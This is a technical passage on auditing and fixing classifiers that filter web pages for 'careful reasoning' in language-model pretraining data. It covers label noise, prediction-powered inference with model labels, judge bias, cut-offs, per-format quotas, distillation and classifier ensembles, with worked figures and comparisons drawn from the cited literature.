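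Label errors make a good classifier look worse than it is. Suppose each annotator mislabels 15% of pages at random, so that any two agree on 74.5%. The table shows how a perfect classifier would score against their labels in the forum and news example.

| Measure | Forum pages, 60% careful | News pages, 20% careful |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| AUC of a perfect classifier, using one annotator's labels | 0.84 | 0.77 |
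| AUC of a perfect classifier, using the majority of three | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The ceiling is lower for news because careful pages are rarer there. When an annotator labels a news page careful, the label is wrong 41% of the time, compared with 11% for forum pages. A lower AUC on news might therefore come from the labels rather than the classifier. An AUC of 0.75 on news is close to the ceiling if one person labelled the pages, but well below it if three people did.

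This calculation assumes that annotators' mistakes are random. If annotators have different standards, for example about whether one sentence is enough to present a critic's view fairly, adding more of them will only identify the most common standard. They may also share a bias, such as trusting polished prose, so they can agree closely and still be wrong.

The developer can measure how well each annotator predicts the majority label of the others, to give readers a baseline for the classifier. Results on pages where all annotators agree are also useful, but those pages are probably easier to judge.

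Li and colleagues found human judgements of limited use for choosing training data, as their sample illustrates. The best and the worst fastText filters both had an AUC of about 0.73 against the majority label. AskLLM, which prompts a language model to judge each page, reached about 0.82 but was a worse filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise warns that agreement with human judgements may not predict how efficiently a model learns from the selected text.

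### Adding labels from a language model

A language model can label thousands of pages cheaply, but its errors may all be in the same direction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to correct for this bias, building on older methods from survey sampling. The model labels a large sample, and both the model and people label a small one. The developer estimates the model's average error from the small sample and subtracts it from the large sample's result.

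Suppose the model labels 10,000 news pages and marks 30% as careful. On another 300 pages, it marks 33% as careful and people mark 24%. The model's rate is 9 points too high on those pages, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 pages is 30 − 9 = 21%.

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(a/n + b/N), where n is the number of human-labelled pages and a is the variance of the difference between the model's labels and the human ones. N is the size of the large sample and b is the variance of the model's labels on it. When the model is accurate, a is small and the margin shrinks.

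A poor model can make the margin wider than it would be with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, λ, which controls how much the estimate relies on the model:

estimate = λ × model's share on the large sample + (human share − λ × model's share) on the small sample

With λ at 0, the model has no influence on the estimate, and with λ at 1, the result is the original correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. In the table, the model wrongly marks 12% of the 300 pages as careful and misses another 3% that people consider careful.

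| Method | Estimated share of careful pages | 95% margin | Human labels needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 24% | 4.8 points | 300 |
| Model labels only | 30% | 0.9 points, ignoring bias | Not comparable |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 21% | 4.4 points | About 370 |
| Tuned correction (λ = 0.6) | 22% | 3.7 points | About 510 |

Using the model's labels alone gives the smallest margin of error but the most misleading estimate. A model that agrees with people on 85% of pages is useful here, but it cannot replace human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also concludes that correcting a model judge's bias requires a human-labelled set, and that the corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone only under some conditions.

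The human-labelled pages must be a random sample of the same kind of page as those the model labels, or the developer must weight them to match. The model must also be independent of the human labels, so a developer who rewrites the prompt until the model matches the 300 labels needs new human labels for the correction. The method corrects only the average, so the individual model labels contain as many errors as before.

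*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) applies the correction separately within strata, such as bands of the model's own scores. In a test on whether a summary is fully supported by its source, 300 human labels gave about as narrow a margin of error as 600 would have given without the model. In a simulation where the model made the same kinds of errors in every stratum, stratifying did not help. The statistical guarantee applies to large samples, so it is less secure with a few dozen labels per format.

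Their method assigns more human labels to strata that are large or where the model's errors vary more. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, similarly recommends more human ratings where the model predicts them poorly. This improves the estimate of the overall average, but an audit that reports on every format still needs a minimum number of labels for each.

### When the judge shares the classifier's preferences

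A language model used to check the classifier may share its bias towards a particular register. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, warns that model judges may give higher scores to longer answers, particular writing styles and systems that resemble themselves. In *CHASE* (2026), three people rated 60 documents and agreed fairly well (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their ratings correlated at only 0.58 with a model judge's. The sample is small, and the ratings covered accuracy, completeness and usefulness, not careful reasoning.

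Judges can also be more accurate on some kinds of text than others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) addresses this by estimating their error rates separately in different strata. Suppose a judge overestimates the share of careful writing by 15 percentage points in journal articles and underestimates it by 15 points in forum replies. In a sample with equal numbers of each, these errors cancel, so a single correction would leave the overall estimate right but the estimate for each format wrong by 15 points. If the classifier is also biased towards academic prose, the judge's labels will appear to confirm its choices.

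Correcting each format separately fixes these averages. The developer can look for the cause by reading the pages that the classifier and the judge both accept but people reject. If most of them are polished articles with little evidence, both models probably score polished prose too highly.

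## Repairing, limiting or replacing the classifier

An audit may show that a classifier ranks pages well but accepts too many careless ones, or that it works on blogs and fails on news. A new cut-off is enough to fix some of these problems, while others need new labels or a different classifier.

### Moving the cut-off

The easiest repair is to change the score a page needs to pass. This can help when careful pages are rarer on the web than on the forum but the classifier still ranks them above careless ones.

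Suppose a share π of texts are careful, and the classifier accepts a share t of the careful texts and a share f of the careless ones. Its precision is then:

precision = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

The earlier classifier accepts 80% of careful texts and 10% of careless ones. Of the texts it accepts, 89% are careful on the forum and 30% are careful on the web. For example, out of 1,000 web pages, 50 of them careful, it accepts 40 careful pages and 95 careless ones.

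A stricter cut-off might accept 40% of careful pages and 1% of careless ones. Precision then rises to about 68%, but the filter keeps 20 of the 50 careful pages instead of 40. To bring precision back to 89%, the classifier would have to accept careful pages at 152 times the rate of careless ones, compared with 8 times at the original cut-off. There may be no cut-off that achieves this.

If the scores are well-calibrated probabilities on the forum, the developer can also convert them to probabilities for web text. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a forum reply is careful. The overall odds that a text is careful are 1 to 1 on the forum and 1 to 19 on the web, so a web page with the same score has odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%. The conversion assumes that the forum and the web differ only in their share of careful texts.

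Neither method changes the order of the pages, so a filter that keeps the top tenth of the whole crawl will keep the same pages after the conversion. If careful and careless news articles get the same spread of scores, and 5% of news articles are careful, about 5% of the accepted articles will be careful at any cut-off.

### Ranking within each format or topic

The developer can instead compare each page only with others of its kind, then decide how much text to take from each group. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this by topic for an open language model. They sorted web pages into 24 topics, scored them with a fastText classifier and divided each topic into 20 equal bands by score, which gave 480 groups. The classifier's positive examples included ELI5 answers and OpenHermes, which the DCLM filter also used, and two collections of chatbot conversations.

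Ettinger and colleagues decided how much of each topic to use by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would work best. Within each topic, a curve sets how often to repeat the pages in each score band. One example curve drops the lowest 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times, the most repetition they allowed. For groups where the audit found the classifier unreliable, a developer could use a flatter curve, or a completely flat one, which amounts to choosing pages at random.

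Ettinger and colleagues divided the web pages by topic but not by format, so a health news report is still ranked against health forum threads. A classifier biased towards forum writing can therefore still rank the threads higher. To prevent this, the developer has to rank pages within each format.

Wettig and colleagues grouped pages by both topic and format. They chose how much text to take from each group to suit two benchmarks, MMLU and HellaSwag. They then used a quality filter to select the best pages in each group, so the cut-off varied between groups. Without a quality filter, the mixture raised average accuracy from 51.6% to 54.6%. It also improved the results of both filters they tested.

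| Filter | Filter alone | Filter with chosen mixture | Gain on the seven other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 56.2% | 1.6 points |
| DCLM | 55.1% | 56.1% | 0.7 points |

The last column excludes the two benchmarks used to choose the mixture, and its gains are smaller. All these figures are averages from question-answering tests, so they don't measure whether the selected pages are more carefully reasoned.

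Taking the same share of every format also has a drawback, because it ignores real differences between formats. In the earlier example, 300 of 500 forum pages and 100 of 500 news pages were careful. One classifier ranked pages perfectly within each format but scored every forum page above every news page. The table shows three ways to keep 400 pages with that classifier.

| Method | Forum pages kept | News pages kept | Careful pages among the 400 |
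|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all pages | 400 | 0 | 300 |
| Equal quotas | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| Quotas based on the audit | 300 | 100 | 400 |

Equal quotas bring back the news pages but are no more precise overall, because they replace 100 careful and 100 careless forum pages with the same numbers of careful and careless news pages. The developer can set better quotas using the audit's estimate of how many pages in each format are careful. With a less accurate classifier, the developer should set each format's cut-off so that the lowest-scoring page accepted is about equally likely to be careful in every format.

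A separate cut-off doesn't help every group of pages. At IBM, Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (*GneissWeb*, 2025) built a dataset of about 10 trillion tokens, partly by removing pages that a readability formula rated as hard to read. They relaxed the limit for science, education, technology and health, where useful pages are often harder to read, and this worked better than a single limit. When they also relaxed it for news and politics or for finance, the models trained on the data did worse. A developer should therefore test each exception before adopting it.

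### Training on more communities and some web pages

If the classifier ranks web pages only slightly better than chance, more varied training data may help. When hedging correlates with high votes on one forum and low votes on another, a classifier trained on both is less likely to reward hedging itself. It can still learn to rely on habits that all the forums share, such as addressing the reader directly.

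Fromm and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach in their experiments on argument quality. They trained models on three of their four datasets and tested them on the fourth. The table shows correlations with human ratings, in per cent.

| Test set | Trained on the same set | Best other single set | All three other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal set 1 | 19.0 | 26.2 | 23.3 |
| Portal set 2 | 47.5 | 42.5 | 49.1 |
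| Crowd set 1 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 38.4 |
| Crowd set 2 | 48.1 | 38.9 | 46.5 |

The mixture did better than training on the test set's own source in three cases, but it clearly beat the best single alternative in only two. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the mixed model trained without portal set 2 did better on that set than the three mixed models trained with it, which scored between 42.0 and 45.8.

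Every mixture in the table also contains another dataset from the same kind of source as the test set. For a developer who wants to score news, the results therefore support adding labelled news articles more strongly than adding posts from another forum.

Labelled web pages will usually be scarce. At the humility study's pace, labelling 2,000 of them would take about 230 hours. If a developer adds those 2,000 pages to 200,000 forum posts, they make up only 1% of the training data. Counting each page 25 times raises their share to 20%, but the classifier may then memorise details of those pages. The developer also needs a separate set of labelled pages for the next audit, because testing a classifier on pages it was trained on will overstate its performance.

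### Training on a language model's labels

Instead of using the votes, a developer can also have a large language model rate a sample of web pages against written criteria. The developer then trains a small classifier to predict those ratings, a method called distillation, and uses it to score the rest of the crawl. The FineWeb-Edu classifier, for example, learned from ratings by Llama-3-70B, according to Wettig and colleagues.

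For careful reasoning, the criteria could be the instructions that annotators used in the audit, with different signs of care for each format. The classifier then learns directly from news and academic pages instead of extrapolating from forum replies.

The developer first has to choose a language model and a prompt. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* used 100 texts for this, of which 50 were Romanian texts annotated by hand and 50 were translated texts that already had FineWeb-Edu scores. Testing on 100 texts can rule out a poor model, but a measured accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points, which is too wide to separate two good models.

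Which pages are labeled also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection, the company that developed Beam, drew several hundred thousand pages from a pool of 522 million for a language model to label. The best sample roughly kept the web's natural mix of pages but added more in rare formats and more that an older classifier had given middling or high scores. Reflection then trained two classifiers on the labels and compared them with existing filters.

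| Test | DCLM filter | FineWeb-Edu | fastText on new labels | In-house classifier on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC against the labelling model | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| AUC on hand-picked pages | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Rank correlation with another model's judgements | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The first row favours the new classifiers because they were trained on labels from the same language model. The hand-picked pages are a fairer test, though the set is small and deliberately difficult. The DCLM filter's near-zero correlation in the last row suggests that its positive examples, which include top-voted answers, teach a classifier little about the quality that these models score. However, that quality is Reflection's own definition of useful training data, which is different from careful reasoning.

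Reflection also trained language models on the selected pages. It reported that matching the results of its in-house classifier on general web text would take about 1.35 times as much computing with the DCLM filter. Reflection has an interest in its own classifier, so this is not an independent comparison.

The two new classifiers were trained on the same labels, so the gap between them shows how much the choice of classifier matters. The gap could be larger for careful reasoning, because fastText can't learn to detect whether a figure supports a claim, even with more labels.

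Larger classifiers are slower. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, reports a two-stage solution. A fastText classifier trained on about 6,000 pages rated by a language model predicted the right score only 54% of the time. An encoder trained on the same ratings reached 71% but processed only 96.5 pages a second. The researchers therefore used the encoder to label about 480,000 pages as keep or discard, then trained a new fastText classifier on those labels.

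The new classifier agreed with the encoder on 94.4% of decisions for unseen text and processed about 8,880 pages a second. At that speed, a billion pages would take 31 hours instead of 120 days. But the 94.4% may include mistakes copied from the encoder, and it can't be compared with the 71% because choosing between keep and discard is easier than choosing an exact score.

Any bias in the original language model, such as a preference for polished prose, can pass to the final classifier, so the developer still needs human labels.

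### What forum labels still add

Forecasting records are a useful check on the language model that produces the labels, even if the developer no longer trains on forum data. They show whether the writer turned out to be right, whereas the model can only rate how careful the text looks.

For example, the developer could have the model rate how careful the reasoning is in written justifications from a forecasting site, without showing it who wrote them or what happened. If the forecasters it rates highly are no more accurate over many questions than those it rates poorly, its ratings may have little to do with accuracy. Zong and colleagues' word-based classifier of forecasters would be a natural baseline. The questions must have been resolved after the model's training data ends, because otherwise outcomes in that data may influence the ratings.

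This check covers only predictions, so a model that passed it might still misjudge a history article or a court report.

Votes are a weaker check, but forum members sometimes know things that a language model doesn't. When experts on a technical forum vote down an answer that the model rates highly, they may have noticed an error. The developer can have people read a sample of these disagreements and add the useful cases to the instructions or the adversarial test set.

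Existing filters based on forum posts are not clearly better or worse than those based on a model's ratings, even for ordinary training data. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares multilingual versions of the DCLM filter and FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu version gave the best results for language models with 1 billion parameters, while the DCLM version was best on average for models with 3 billion and 8 billion. Wettig and colleagues found that the DCLM filter's lead over FineWeb-Edu disappeared once both used the same mixture of topics and formats. A developer who compared the two only on small models, or without controlling the mixture, could pick the wrong one.

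### Keeping the classifier to forum-like pages

A classifier that fails on news may still be useful on forums. The developer can identify each page's format first and use the classifier only on formats where the audit supports it. Q&A forums and comment sections make up about 9% of the crawl that Wettig and colleagues sorted, or 18 billion of its 200 billion tokens. Adding personal blogs would raise this to 32%, but blogs vary so much that they need their own audit.

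Other web forums can also differ from those in the training data. For example, classifiers trained on Stack Overflow did noticeably worse on other developer discussions. A web page often contains a whole thread, while the classifier learned from single replies, so the developer should score each reply separately where the page's layout makes that possible.

Reflection handles its web data in a similar way, but divides it by subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that classifiers first pick out pages about mathematics, code and other technical subjects, and each group then goes through its own filters. Reflection found that a common set of general rules, designed for ordinary pages, would have removed between 80% and 88% of the text in each group of technical pages it kept.

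A developer who restricts the classifier to some pages needs another way to select the rest. They can train a second classifier on a language model's labels, or use only basic cleaning and choose pages at random. Reflection used only simpler rules, not a quality classifier, for its mathematics pages. Random selection keeps the proportion of carefully reasoned news about the same as in the crawl, whereas a classifier that favours forum habits selects against such news.

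### Combining classifiers

The developer may be able to use both forum votes and a language model's labels. Gohari and colleagues combined the DCLM filter with a second fastText classifier, whose positive examples were 190,000 synthetic documents and 10,000 web pages that a language model had rated as educational. They kept a page if either classifier accepted it and it passed at least one of two simpler checks, one for readability and one for unusual text.

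They compared this rule with several alternatives, setting the cut-offs so that each rule kept at least 10 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. Language models trained on the filtered data averaged 51.7% on a set of benchmarks when either classifier could accept a page, and 51.3% when both had to. The unfiltered data gave 50.7%. These differences are small, and none of the five rules used only one of the two classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

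The ensemble also kept about two-thirds of the text, whereas a filter for careful reasoning might keep a tenth. DCLM-Baseline, a smaller dataset filtered more strictly with the DCLM filter alone, did better than GneissWeb on the same benchmarks (61.4% against 58.4%). Gohari and colleagues accepted this trade-off because they wanted a larger dataset.

For a strict filter, requiring both classifiers to accept a page may be better. Suppose 5% of pages are careful, each classifier accepts 80% of careful pages and 10% of careless ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. About 30% of the pages accepted by one classifier would then be careful, compared with about 77% of those accepted by both. However, the filter would keep 64% of careful pages instead of 80%.

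| Rule | Careful pages accepted | Careless pages accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Either classifier accepts | 96% | 19% | 21% |
| Both classifiers accept | 64% | 1% | 77% |

Two classifiers are likely to share some mistakes, so requiring them to agree will help less than this. It could also remove most careful news articles if one of them is a forum classifier that rarely accepts news. Requiring agreement therefore makes sense only in formats where both classifiers passed the audit.

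### Choosing a remedy from the audit

The table below matches common audit results to the remedies above. Its AUC figures are rough guides, and the developer should compare them with the highest AUC that annotator disagreement allows. If the margin of error is too wide to tell which of two rows applies, labelling more pages takes less work than choosing the wrong remedy.

| Audit result | Remedy | What to check afterwards |
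|---|---|---|
| AUC within each format is about 0.8 or higher, but too many accepted pages are careless | Raise the cut-off | How many careful pages the stricter filter rejects |
| AUC is high within each format, but one format crowds out the others | Rank within formats and set quotas from the audit | Whether the last pages accepted in each format are about equally careful |
| AUC is high on forums and blogs but close to 0.5 on news or academic prose | Use the classifier only on the formats where it works | How well the developer's method for the other formats selects careful pages |
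| AUC is between about 0.6 and 0.7 in most formats | Add communities and labelled web pages; until then, give high scores only a little extra weight | AUC on labelled pages that the classifier has not trained on |
| AUC is close to 0.5 or lower in most formats | Train a new classifier on a language model's labels | Agreement with human labels, not just with the language model |
| Results are good on ordinary pages, but humble-sounding pages without evidence score highly | Add such pages to the training data as negatives, or remove the phrases the classifier relies on | Results on new examples of the same problem |
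| A distilled classifier agrees with the language model but not with people | Revise the instructions or change the language model, then label the pages again | Agreement on human-labelled pages that played no part in the revision |
| A distilled classifier disagrees with a language model that people agree with | Use a larger classifier or more labels | Accuracy on long pages, and the time needed to score the crawl |
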